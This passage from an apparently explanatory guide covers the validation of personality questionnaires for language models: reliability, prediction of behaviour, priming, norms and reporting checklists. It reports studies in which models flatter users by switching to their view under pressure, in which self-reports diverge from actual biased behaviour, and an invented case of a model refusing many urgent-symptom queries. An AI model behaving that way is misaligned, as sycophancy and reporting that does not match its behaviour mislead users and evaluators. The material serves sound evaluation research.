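The number of unrelated models needed depends on which difference the study is meant to detect. The table gives the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting each difference at the 5 per cent significance level, assuming the invented correlations are the true ones.

| Conclusion | Models needed |
|---|---|
| Verbosity's same-trait correlation (0.45) is above zero | About 37 |
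| The questionnaire correlation (0.60) exceeds caution's same-trait correlation (0.15) | About 56 |
| Caution's same-trait correlation (0.15) is above zero | About 350 |
| The questionnaire correlation (0.60) exceeds verbosity's same-trait correlation (0.45) | About 375 |

Fifty or sixty unrelated models could be enough to reveal a failure as bad as caution's, but deciding a case as close as verbosity's would take several hundred. Larger matrices also produce more chance findings. Five traits measured by three methods give 15 scores and 105 correlations, and about five of those correlations would look significant even if nothing were related.

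Simulating respondents makes large samples easy to obtain, as in the study of 18 models, but the results are about role-play. Benchmarks of ability may offer a better precedent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's criteria to 56 AI benchmarks, treating models as the respondents, and checks whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do. Developers of personality tests could use the same design by giving the same models several tests in several formats.

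No AI-native instrument appears to have received a full multitrait-multimethod analysis. Contreras reports a table under that name, but it correlates the five AI-native traits with the human Big Five, and both questionnaires use the same five-point agreement format. Each trait is therefore measured by only one method. The largest correlation was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none of the 25 correlations was significant after correction for multiple testing. This somewhat supports the claim that the new traits differ from the Big Five, but a sample of only 25 models could easily miss a moderate correlation.

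Contreras also collected human ratings of the same five traits, so most of the data needed for a proper matrix exist and are public. The published figures already suggest that the questionnaire may not meet the third criterion. Guardedness correlated with deference at −0.64 on the questionnaire, but self-reported guardedness had only a weak negative correlation with human-rated guardedness.

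## Testing scores against behaviour

Criterion validity is how well a test's scores predict a criterion such as behaviour outside the test. For example, if a model agrees with "Before I suggest a dose, I tend to ask what else the person takes", anyone can ask it about doses and check whether it asks that question first.

### Recording the behaviour

The behaviour to record depends on the claim being tested. The hospital's supplier wants to know whether a model handles medical questions carefully, so it should collect messages like those patients send, about doses, urgent symptoms and minor complaints. Without the minor complaints, a model that attaches a warning to everything would look ideal. The supplier should put each message in a fresh conversation, with the hospital's system prompt but without the questionnaire. If the questionnaire were included, the model's answers to it would be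 part of the input when the model replied to the patient, and the supplier would mostly learn whether the model stays consistent with those answers.

Clinicians then rate the replies against written criteria, such as whether a reply includes a question about other medicines before it gives a dose. They shouldn't know which model wrote a reply or how that model scored on the questionnaire, because a rater who expects caution may rate a vague reply too highly. At least two clinicians should rate each reply independently, so the supplier can measure how well they agree.

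A behaviour score based on too few messages is unreliable even if the raters agree perfectly. Suppose models reply carefully to 70 per cent of messages on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between models. With 56 messages per model, chance adds a variance of about 0.7 × 0.3/56 = 0.00375 to the true variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. The reliability is then 0.0025/0.00625 = 0.40. Raising it to 0.80 would take about 340 messages per model.

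The last step is to correlate the questionnaire scores with the behaviour scores, using one pair of numbers per model.

### Across models or within one model

Researchers often calculate a different correlation by changing the settings of a single model and checking whether its self-report and behaviour move together. The two correlations can have opposite signs, as in this invented example.

| Model | System prompt | Caution score | Careful replies |
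|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral | 2.0 | 60% |
| A | "Be concise" | 2.4 | 50% |
| B | Neutral | 3.0 | 70% |
| B | "Be concise" | 3.4 | 60% |
| C | Neutral | 4.0 | 80% |
| C | "Be concise" | 4.4 | 70% |

Ranking the models by average caution score gives the same order as ranking them by how carefully they reply. Within every model, though, the prompt that raises the caution score makes the replies less careful. The correlation across models and the correlation within a model therefore need separate evidence. A supplier choosing a model needs the first, while a developer adjusting a system prompt needs the second.

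### How high a correlation can go

The correction for random error, used earlier on the caution and verbosity matrix, divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. It assumes the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, so they increase both variances but leave the covariance unchanged. Since a true correlation can't exceed 1, the same square root is a ceiling on the observed one. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90 and the behaviour score 0.40, the ceiling is √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60. An observed correlation of 0.30 then corrects to 0.30/0.60 = 0.50.

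The supplier has to use the actual questionnaire score, errors included, so it should correct the correlation only for unreliability in the behaviour measure. This gives 0.30/√0.40 = 0.47.

A small number of models adds uncertainty that no correction removes. The usual confidence interval for a correlation uses the transformation

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.40 and 25 models, z is 0.42 and the margin of error is 1.96/√22 = 0.42. Converted back to correlations, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.69, so the questionnaire could be nearly useless or a good predictor. Correcting for unreliability widens the interval. In the example above, with 25 models, the interval around the corrected 0.50 would run from −0.18 to slightly above 1, even if the reliabilities were known exactly.

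### Big Five scores and behaviour within a model

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether self-reports predict behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used two questionnaires written for people, the Big Five Inventory and a test of self-regulation. They also adapted four tasks from psychology:

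- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones cost points.
- Implicit bias: the model pairs words for social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions, states its confidence, and states it again on review. This task gives two scores, one for whether its confidence matches its accuracy and one for whether its confidence stays the same.
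- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees a user disagree and answers again. The score is how often it switches to the user's side.

Each model answered under 27 conditions, which combined three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs. Han and colleagues estimated how each trait related to each behaviour separately for each model, and compared the direction of the relationship with findings in people. About 24 per cent of the relationships were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the expected direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

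Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, the direction matched that found in humans in 64 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance, and one such result among 12 models is weak evidence that size helps.

These are correlations within models, and the low reliability of the trait scores limits how large they can be. A later experiment by much of the same team ran the Big Five Inventory in two sessions with matched prompts, temperatures and seeds. Within a model, trait scores from the two sessions correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10. Each model's average was stable, but the small variation around it was almost all noise. With a reliability of 0.10, even a perfect measure of behaviour couldn't correlate with the score above √0.10 = 0.32, and a true correlation of 0.20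 would appear as 0.06. The near-random directions of Han and colleagues' correlations are therefore roughly what one would expect whether or not the traits are related to behaviour.

The persona experiment is better evidence because it produced large changes in self-report. Prompts describing an agreeable character raised self-reported agreeableness, and prompts describing self-control raised self-reported self-regulation. Research on people suggests that the agreeable prompts should have increased sycophancy and the self-control prompts should have reduced risk-taking. But across three ways of writing the prompts, sycophancy changed little and inconsistently, and risk-taking didn't change significantly. A developer who judged the prompts only by questionnaire would have thought they worked.

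### Sexism, racism and morality across models

Jung and colleagues compared models with one another, which is closer to what the supplier needs. They paired each of three human tests with a task that people might give a chatbot.

| Human test | Task | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, 22 items | Write 48 reference letters for men and women of the same ages and occupations | How far word choice follows gender stereotypes |
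| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, 8 items | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users, in 200 prompts | How much better off the neighbourhoods suggested to white users are |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 30 items | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | How often the advice favours a value, such as care or loyalty |

Most of the 17 models answered reworded items about as consistently as 144 people who answered both versions. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 per cent of the sexism items when the options were reversed.

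The tests correlated as expected, but only moderately or weakly. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need protection) with respect for authority at 0.43, and hostile sexism with fairness at −0.37. These results give modest support for the expected relations, because with only 17 models the 95% confidence interval for the 0.47 correlation runs from about zero to 0.78.

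One model couldn't follow the task instructions, which left 16 for the comparison with behaviour. The correlations for the five moral values were negative or weakly positive. Random variation between runs can't explain the negative correlations for sexism and racism. The behaviour scores have a reliability of about 0.83 for sexism and 0.99 for racism, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations over five seeds.

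Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. That would explain why a model can reject sexist statements and still write stereotyped letters.

Part of the mismatch may come from the behaviour measures, though. The published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". An ordinary letter about a woman will therefore usually contain more of these words than the same letter about a man, so the sexism score depends partly on how often a model uses pronouns.

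The racism score has a different weakness, because a model that picked neighbourhoods at random would score about zero and look unbiased. Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models, scored 0.01, while Qwen 2.5 72B scored 3.21. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but treat Black users worse. Size could produce both results, since a larger model may be better at identifying both the acceptable answer and the rich neighbourhoods. Comparing models of similar size could test this, but 16 models are too few to do it well.

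GPT-4o judged the moral advice, and its verdicts matched human labels for 88 of 100 sampled replies. That is good agreement for single replies, but the models' fairness scores ranged only from 0.59 to 0.71. If the judge made slightly more errors on one model's style than on another's, the ranking could change.

Even with these doubts, nothing in the study supports using the three tests to predict behaviour. Newer kinds of test don't clearly solve the problem either. Contreras found an average correlation of only 0.09 between AI-native scales and human ratings of behaviour. *ActTraitBench* (2026) concludes from earlier research that static self-reports don't capture robust behavioural tendencies.

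### Asking about one specific behaviour

A questionnaire might predict a behaviour better if it asked about that behaviour directly. In people, Big Five traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours above about 0.20, while a stated intention to do something correlates with doing it at about 0.47. The second figure comes from research on the theory of planned behaviour, which says that people's behaviour depends on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have.

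In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik and seven co-authors (June 2026) compared the human Big Five Inventory with an adapted questionnaire in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. They used the four tasks from *The Personality Illusion*. The adapted questionnaire's items were based on the theory of planned behaviour and written for each task. The risk-taking version, for example, included "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently".

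Each set of specific items came in two versions that named contrasting policies, such as loss-averse and gain-seeking play. Running both versions with 27 combinations of prompt, temperature and seed gave about 54 observations per model and task. Kocielnik and colleagues correlated how strongly a model endorsed a policy with how well its behaviour fitted that policy, then averaged the correlations across models. They did this once with the questionnaire and task in the same conversation and once with them in separate conversations.

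| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | How well behaviour matched between the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the specific items averaged 0.40 over the first three tasks, within the usual range for human intentions. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on those tasks.

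The comparison with people is too favourable, because the items name a policy that can influence both self-report and behaviour. A model that has just read several statements about loss-averse play may endorse the policy and then follow it. To remove this shared influence, Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted each model's results under one policy from its results under the other, with the same settings. For risk-taking, the differences in self-report and behaviour still correlated at 0.46. For sycophancy, the correlation fell to −0.02, so larger changes in self-report did not go with larger changes in behaviour.

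### Priming and the separated conversations

Priming, in which text earlier in a conversation changes what the model does later, explains the sycophancy result. The models switched to the user's opinion in 0 per cent of dilemmas after questionnaire items about independent judgement, 43 per cent after items about deferring when uncertain, and 55 per cent with no questionnaire in the conversation.

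The self-reports were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two set-ups. The behaviour changed because the questionnaire had been removed. A safety tester who asked about independence and then tested for it in the same conversation could report that a model resists pressure, even though it gives in to more than half of users who don't begin with a questionnaire.

A general personality test can have the same effect on the behaviour a researcher is about to measure, even if its items don't mention that behaviour. With the Big Five Inventory in the conversation, the switching rate was 17 per cent, and the models turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9.

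Earlier text has little effect on implicit bias. The models linked social groups with stereotyped words about equally strongly whether or not they had answered a questionnaire, probably because training had fixed those associations. Separating the conversations did not change the correlation because there was no priming effect to remove.

The correlation for implicit bias is negative, meaning that stronger endorsement of a policy goes with behaviour that fits it less well. This does not mean that a model is more biased the more it intends to be fair. Suppose a model always shows the same strong bias, and endorses unbiased sorting at 6 out of 7 and fast, intuitive sorting at 3 out of 7. Its behaviour fits the first policy badly and the second well, so the correlation is negative even though the bias never changed.

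The data fit this reading. The observations form two clusters, one for each policy, and when Kocielnik and colleagues took differences between the policies, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16. They interpret the negative correlation as a sign that safety training shapes what models report more than it shapes their associations. That may be right, but the negative correlation doesn't help identify which of two models is more biased.

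Self-reports match behaviour best on honesty, with an average correlation of 0.53, but the correlation varies widely between models. In separate conversations, it was 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.15 or below for seven other models. Over all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. Giving the models personas made their self-reports steadier, but none of the other nine gained a positive correlation with behaviour.

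Self-report seems to predict behaviour when two conditions hold. The behaviour must stay much the same whether or not the questionnaire is in the conversation, and the model must endorse the policy it follows. Sycophancy fails the first condition and implicit bias fails the second. A tester can easily check the first condition by running the behavioural task with and without a questionnaire before it.

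None of this shows that specific items can rank models. In separate conversations, models' average endorsement was essentially unrelated to their average fit. The design may hide a link, because good fit with one policy often means poor fit with its opposite, so the two cancel in a model's average. For the Big Five, Kocielnik and colleagues did find that models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as theory predicts, even though neuroticism didn't predict risk-taking within a model. This was one of eight links they examined in 11 models, and another significant link, between openness and implicit bias, ran in the opposite direction to the one theory predicts.

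### Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too

Defenders of personality tests can reply that a low correlation is normal, and that if human traits correlate with a specific behaviour at 0.20 or less, it would be unfair to demand a higher correlation from language models. Finding a correlation near zero in 11 or 25 models doesn't rule out a true correlation of 0.20, because detecting one that size with 80 per cent power takes about 194 independent models.

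The reply is weaker when researchers average many acts. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.20 with any one act, and single acts correlate at 0.10 with each other. The trait's correlation with the average of k acts is

0.20 × √[k / (1 + 0.10(k − 1))]

which is 0.53 for 20 acts. The model studies already average over many trials, such as 52 dilemmas for sycophancy and 20 rounds of the card game. If models had broad traits like people's, those averages should correlate with the traits more strongly than single choices do. But 52 dilemmas are still one kind of situation, and a broad trait is supposed to show across many kinds. A fairer test of agreeableness would average behaviour over perhaps twenty different tasks and correlate the result with the trait across a large set of models.

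The comparison with people also doesn't explain the negative correlations in Jung and colleagues' study, where the tests measured particular attitudes and the tasks were chosen to match them. Nor does it explain why items about one specific behaviour stopped predicting sycophancy once they were no longer in the conversation.

The reply does not matter to the hospital's supplier. If caution scores correlate with careful medical answers at 0.20, they account for only 4 per cent of the variance between models in how careful those answers are. Validating the questionnaire would require testing models on a few hundred patient messages, and the supplier would learn far more from those answers than from the questionnaire scores.

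## Choosing norms and a reference population

Even a caution score that predicted behaviour well would need something to compare it with. A model that averages 3.8 on a five-point caution scale is above the midpoint, but such a score might be common among models if the items are mildly worded and rare if they are strongly worded. Norms provide the comparison by describing how scores are distributed in a reference population, usually with a mean and standard deviation or a table of percentiles.

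A standard score, or z-score, is the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

z = (score − mean of the reference pool) / standard deviation of the pool

A score's percentile is the percentage of the pool that scores lower. The same score of 3.8 has quite different percentiles in two hypothetical pools, assuming scores in both follow a bell curve.

| Pool | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score of 3.8 | Percentile |
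|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | 0.2 | +1.5 | 93rd |
| Second | 4.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 31st |

A supplier could correctly advertise a model as more cautious than 93 per cent of its rivals while a competitor correctly called it less cautious than most, if each compared it with a different pool of models.

Small pools make norms imprecise. The standard error of a z-score is roughly √[1/n + z²/(2(n − 1))], where n is the number of independent models in the pool. With 25 models, a z-score of 1.5 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.9 to 2.1 (the 82nd to the 98th percentile), before allowing for error in the model's own score.

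Norms also apply only to the prompt and settings that produced them. Across the three prompts in Gupta and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's extraversion score varied by as much as 2.1 points, more than ten times the first pool's standard deviation. A norming study could instead average each model's scores over many question orders and paraphrases, like those Tosato and colleagues used to measure instability.

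### Candidate populations

| Reference population | Question it can answer | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|
| People | Is the model more cautious than most people? | The test works the same way in models and people |
| All available models | Is the model unusual among those that exist? | Someone can list them and decide which variants count |
| Widely used models | Is it unusual among the models people actually meet? | Usage figures exist, and the test settings match those in use |
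| Models of one size or family | Is it unusual for its kind? | The group is large enough to estimate a mean and a spread |
| Earlier versions of the same model | Did the update change its score? | The old version, or its scores from the same test and prompt, are still available |

The hospital's supplier may not need any of these populations, because it can directly compare the few models it can buy. To check an update, it needs the measurement error rather than the spread of scores in a reference population. In the earlier reliability example, with ten wordings and three runs of each, the gap between two models had a standard error of 0.21, so a rise of 0.3 points after an update would be inconclusive.

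People are a convenient reference population because the data already exist. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* compares models with 603,322 people who answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. The researchers started with 1,015,341 records from a public dataset and kept those that had valid answers to every item and were the only submission from their internet address. For each trait, they calculated the human mean, the standard deviation and the range containing the middle 95 per cent of people. They present the comparison as purely descriptive and do not assume measurement invariance, which using human norms for models would require.

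Without invariance, a percentile can be badly wrong. Suppose models' answers run 0.4 points higher than those of equally agreeable people, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. A model exactly as agreeable as the average person would score at the 72nd percentile. Invariance is hard to assume for the Big Five because the human factor structure fit Sühr and colleagues' data poorly. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) adds that human trait frameworks encode statistical regularities of human samples, which may not transfer to models.

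The comparison of models with 603,322 people is also uneven because each model's score averages ten administrations, five in each of two languages, while each person's score comes from one. Averaging reduces noise in the models' scores but not in the people's, so models would look more alike than people even if the models' traits varied just as much.

Human standards can also enter through category labels. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses human questionnaires to classify models by attachment style and temperament, categories that psychologists developed for people. On some of the study's scales, including depression and anxiety, the standard deviation could be more than twice the mean, so one model could fall on either side of a clinical cut-off on different occasions.

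Some researchers use less conventional reference sets. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 22 models with 2,000 fictional characters. This can show which characters a model's self-description resembles, but not whether the model is more cautious than other chatbots. Fictional characters can't fill in questionnaires, so the comparison also mixes the models' self-ratings with others' ratings of the characters.

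A researcher without human data might ask a language model to simulate the reference population. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that simulated employees' answers varied too little and were too consistent. The best of their 37 models scored 0.81 on an overall measure of psychometric similarity to human data. A purely statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82, and real answers from the same people scored 0.89. If simulated norms had half the true standard deviation, every z-score would double. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), which concerns a different kind of norm, ratings of words, recommends using model-generated ratings only to supplement human ones.

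### A study of 244 models

Norms are useful only if members of the reference population differ on the trait. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested whether models differ on the Big Five. They first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories. The original human items had insufficient content validity, but items adapted for language models could reach a sufficient level. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

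Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in personality scores. Four of the five traits were so highly correlated, at 0.92 or above, that they effectively formed a single trait. When base models were compared with their instruction-tuned variants, alignment training appeared to have systematically shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. The researchers conclude that the scores don't measure an equivalent of human personality, and that using them to compare or govern models is misleading.

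How much the 3 per cent undermines a ranking depends on what makes up the other 97 per cent. If it is all random noise, a single score from each of two randomly chosen models would put them in the right order only about 56 per cent of the time, and a reliability of 0.80 would require averaging about 130 scores per model. But some of the 97 per cent may be differences between traits, such as every model scoring higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. Those differences don't affect a ranking on one trait, so the order could be more stable than it would be if the 97 per cent were all noise.

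Even a stable ranking of models would be of little use if the gaps between them were small. If the total standard deviation were one point, the standard deviation between models would be √0.03 = 0.17 points. A model could then move from the 50th to the 84th percentile by answering 4 instead of 3 on about one item in six. Its percentile would not show how small this difference is, because percentiles run from 0 to 100 in any pool, however close the scores are.

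Much of the remaining difference may not reflect the trait. Meyer and colleagues attributed 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models to response bias. If response bias had the same share among the 244 models, trait differences would account for only 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of the total variance. This estimate is rough at best, since the two studies used different models and items.

Four of the Big Five traits, with correlations of 0.92, effectively form a single dimension, so most of a Big Five profile is redundant. A model 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on one of the four would typically be about 1.4 above it on the other three, and a buyer might mistake this for four separate strengths. The single dimension could be social desirability, which would fit the shift between base and instruction-tuned models. Because of that shift, an ordinary chatbot might look unusually agreeable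 in a reference pool with many base models just because it had undergone alignment training.

Models did differ on Contreras's AI-native scales, where the standard deviation between models ranged from 0.32 to 0.66 points. Part of that spread probably comes from how Contreras selected the items, since Contreras dropped items with low loadings, including those on which the models barely differed.

### Building a pool of models

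A norming study of people usually starts with a population, such as the adults of one country, and samples from it. Models have no comparable natural population. A developer can release one model or ten, and anyone with an open-weight model can fine-tune it and publish the result. Contreras chose 25 models that varied in size, country and architecture, but they don't represent a defined population. Most of Meyer and colleagues' models were open-weight, so their average would be weak evidence about proprietary models.

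Ordinary test practice suggests defining the population before choosing the models. A tester might define it as "instruction-tuned models sold for general use through an API in March 2026", then list every model that qualifies and explain any omissions.

Related models also make a pool look larger than it is. The 244 models average about five per family. If families were equal in size and scores within a family correlated at 0.5, the 244 models would be equivalent to about 80 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for repeated runs.

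Published research offers some ways to handle dependence between related models. Contreras gave each model equal weight and repeated the factor analysis, leaving out each developer's models in turn. OpenAI's models still carry 16 per cent of the total weight, compared with 6 per cent if each of the 17 developers counted equally. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* describes mixed-effects models, which add a term for each source of dependence, such as several answers from one person. A researcher could add a term for model family in the same way.

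Survey practice suggests a simpler method, which is to give each family the same total weight:

weight of a model = 1 / (number of families × number of models in its family)

Suppose one developer has released six models that all score 4.2, and four others have released one each, scoring 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8.

| Weighting | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score of a new model at 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
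| Equal weight per model | 3.92 | 0.37 | −0.3 |
| Equal weight per family | 3.64 | 0.34 | +0.5 |

The choice of weights determines whether the new model counts as more or less cautious than average. Weighting model families equally suits questions about how developers' models differ, while weighting by usage suits questions about the models people encounter. Both require defining a family, which is difficult when one company fine-tunes another's model. A report should show whether its conclusion holds under other choices.

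Reference pools also go out of date quickly. Contreras tested GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, from the same year, includes GPT-5.5. If newer models raised the mean of the first invented pool from 3.5 to 3.7, the model at 3.8 would fall from the 93rd to the 69th percentile even though its score stayed the same. Publishers of human tests also have to update their norms, but usually over years rather than months.

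The remedies for outdated norms come from ordinary test practice rather than from research on models. Every norm table should include the testing dates and the exact model versions tested. If the reference pool changes but the test doesn't, the tester can keep the raw scores and report one z-score against the old pool and another against the new one.

When the test itself changes, perhaps because its items have leaked into training data, the tester needs a link between the old and new scales. One method is to give both versions to the same set of anchor models and convert old scores with

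new score = new mean + (new SD / old SD) × (old score − old mean)

where the means and standard deviations (SD) come from the anchors. If the anchors average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the old test, and 3.7 with 0.25 on the new one, an old score of 3.8 becomes 3.7 + 1.25 × 0.3, or about 4.1.

Open-weight models make good anchors because a saved copy stays the same and can't learn items written after its training. Over time, though, the anchors will differ more from current models, and a score conversion that works for them may fail for new ones. Testers should add recent models to the anchor set at each update. Scores can't be converted between tests that measure different traits, whatever formula is used.

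### Scoring against a fixed standard

On Contreras's deference scale, the 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. A norm table would rank the model at 1.98 as the most deferential in the pool by self-report, even though it disagreed, on average, with deferential descriptions of itself. A model's absolute score may matter more to a buyer than its rank in the pool.

Contreras standardises scores within the 25 models and does not claim to rank particular models. Those models serve as a comparison pool and do not provide norms for a defined population. Other developers of AI-native instruments may have published norms, but a user should check for them before accepting a claim that a model scores "high".

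The alternative is to score behaviour against a fixed standard, as a driving examiner judges whether a candidate can drive safely regardless of how other candidates perform. The hospital could require a model to handle at least 95 per cent of patient messages about doses carefully, with clinicians defining "carefully" in advance. In ordinary test practice, experts set such a pass mark by judging what performance is minimally acceptable, and they should record their reasons.

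The result still has sampling error. A model that handles 291 of 300 messages carefully scores 97 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 94 to 98 per cent, so the model hasn't clearly met the standard. With 294 careful replies, the interval starts just above 95 per cent.

A fixed standard needs no reference population, and new releases don't change what a pass means. This approach also fits Jung and colleagues' recommendation to use behavioural tests close to real tasks, provided the tests rest on theory and cover the important parts of the construct. A questionnaire score can't easily replace the behavioural test. Setting a pass mark of 3.8 on a caution questionnaire would require evidence that models scoring 3.8 or more handle patients' messages carefully enough, and current self-reports barely predict behaviour.

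Fixed standards also have weaknesses. The pass mark may be too low, or the messages may leave out the most dangerous situations. If all the models pass, the standard doesn't help the supplier choose between them. The supplier could then compare their results on the same messages, but only to choose among models that are already safe enough.

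## What a validation report should state

A supplier who reads that a model scored 3.8 on caution, or met a fixed standard, depends on what the testers wrote down. Several checklists exist for studies that use language models. TRIPOD-LLM, a health care checklist described in *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and GUIDE-LLM covers behavioural science. Lin points out that such checklists standardise what researchers disclose but don't settle what evidence a claim needs. A report on a psychological test therefore also needs the information found in the manual of a human test, such as the test's intended use, reliability and norms.

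### The checklist

The entries below combine Lin's workflow and the seven requirements with ordinary test manuals.

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Intended use, and uses the developers warn against | The evidence supports particular uses, and buyers may assume others |
| Exact model version, access route and dates | One product name can cover several versions, and a web interface may add memory or custom instructions |
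| System prompt and full item wording | Both are part of the test, so a summary isn't enough to repeat it |
| Temperature, seeds, number of runs and wordings | They show how much chance and wording could have moved the score |
| Option order, and whether earlier items stayed in view | Either can change the answers |
| Refusals and unreadable answers, by model and item | They may cluster on the items that matter most |
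| Exclusions, with the score before and after | A tester can shift a score by choosing what to drop |
| Scoring code and raw replies | Others can then find mistakes in reading or reversing the answers |
| Every coefficient, with an interval and the number of models | A favourable coefficient alone can hide the failed checks |
| Reference pool and its testing dates | "High" means nothing without a comparison |
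| Deviations from a preregistered plan (one filed before data collection) | Readers can tell planned tests from those chosen after seeing the results |

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes what researchers must report from what they should report, and specifies whether some information belongs in the paper or the supplement. In a validation report, the warnings about use, the model version and the coefficients belong in the main text, because many readers will read only that. The test items and code can go in a supplement.

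Even a careful version entry can be incomplete. The checklist in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, lists one model as "chatgpt-4o-latest, March 27, 2025 snapshot", accessed from March to June 2025. This is far more precise than "GPT-4o", but a name ending in "latest" normally refers to the newest version, so readers would also want the date of each run. For a model run on the researchers' own computers, the entry should also say whether the model was compressed, because a compressed copy can answer differently from the original. The experiments in *R.U.Psycho?*, for example, used copies with weights stored in only four bits to save memory.

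The access route includes any software between the researcher and the model. Lin warns that some of it may store a reply and return it when the same question is asked again. Thirty runs could then produce thirty copies of one answer, which would make reliability across runs perfect but meaningless.

A report should count refusals and unreadable answers separately for each model, because the rates vary widely and an overall percentage would hide the differences. In *R.U.Psycho?*, 54.6 per cent of Zephyr 7B's answers to three versions of a moral dilemma were unusable, compared with none of GPT-4o's.

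Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, report exclusions in a way others could copy. They asked a Llama 3.1 base model to rate how winning or losing money would feel, from −50 to +50. Of 4,800 answers, 4,626 were readable. A quality check flagged 269 of those:

- 191 that repeated the amount of money instead of rating it
- 77 from one simulated participant who met an exclusion rule
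- 1 outside the scale

With the flagged answers included, the average predicted rating was +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Without them, the averages were +43 and −33. Readers can see that the flagged answers didn't create the difference between gains and losses.

Deviations from the analysis plan matter because language models make extra analyses easy to run. A researcher who tries five wordings, three temperatures, two option orders and two exclusion rules has 60 possible results and could publish the most favorable one. Lin allows researchers to depart from a plan if they explain why and report the original analysis next to the revised one. Researchers should also disclose any prompts they tried and abandoned.

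### A failed entry and its repair

This invented entry fails almost every line of the checklist:

> Model A completed a 40-item caution questionnaire. The scale was reliable (α = 0.91). After invalid answers were removed, Model A scored 3.8, which is high. It is well suited to giving medical advice.

Nobody could repeat this test, and alpha doesn't show whether the score would survive a change of wording. The entry also gives no evidence for its last sentence. A repaired version might look like this:

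| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Use | Comparing how models describe their own caution; not for choosing a medical chatbot |
| Model | Model A, snapshot of 14 May 2026, developer's API, 3–9 September 2026 |
| Materials | System prompt, 40 items and ten wordings of each, all in the supplement |
| Administration | Temperature 1.0; every wording in both option orders with seeds 1 and 2; 1,600 separate conversations |
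| Unusable answers | 48 refusals, 40 of them on three items about urgent symptoms; 16 unreadable replies |
| Other exclusions | None |
| Score | 3.8 (95 per cent interval 3.5 to 4.1); still 3.8 if refusals count as the most cautious answer |
| Reliability across wordings | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.91), from 30 models |
| Correlation with clinicians' ratings of replies | 0.15 (−0.22 to 0.48), from the same 30 models |
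| Reference pool | Those 30 models, tested in September 2026; mean 3.5, standard deviation 0.35 |
| Position in the pool | 0.9 standard deviations above the mean (interval about 0 to 1.7) |
| Scoring | Code and raw replies in a public archive |
| Deviations | The plan had twelve wordings, but two changed the meaning of the items; with all twelve, the score is 3.7 |

The same score supports different conclusions. Model A may be no more cautious than the average model in the pool, and the score's correlation with clinicians' ratings is too weak to support using it to choose a medical chatbot. Model A also refused in a third of the 120 conversations about urgent symptoms, which reveals a weakness in the test.

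### A whole experiment in one file

Much of this information can go into a file that a computer can run. Ye and colleagues cite the *R.U.Psycho?* framework for this approach. Its configuration file uses JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and contains four main parts:

- the models
- the prompt template
- any personas
- the questionnaire, with its instructions, questions and answer options

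The file can also hold smaller settings, such as seeds. The software puts every question to each combination of model, persona and seed. It then cleans the replies, looks for refusals and matches each reply to an answer option, marking ambiguous replies as inconclusive. Another team can repeat the procedure from the same file, or test a different model by changing one entry.

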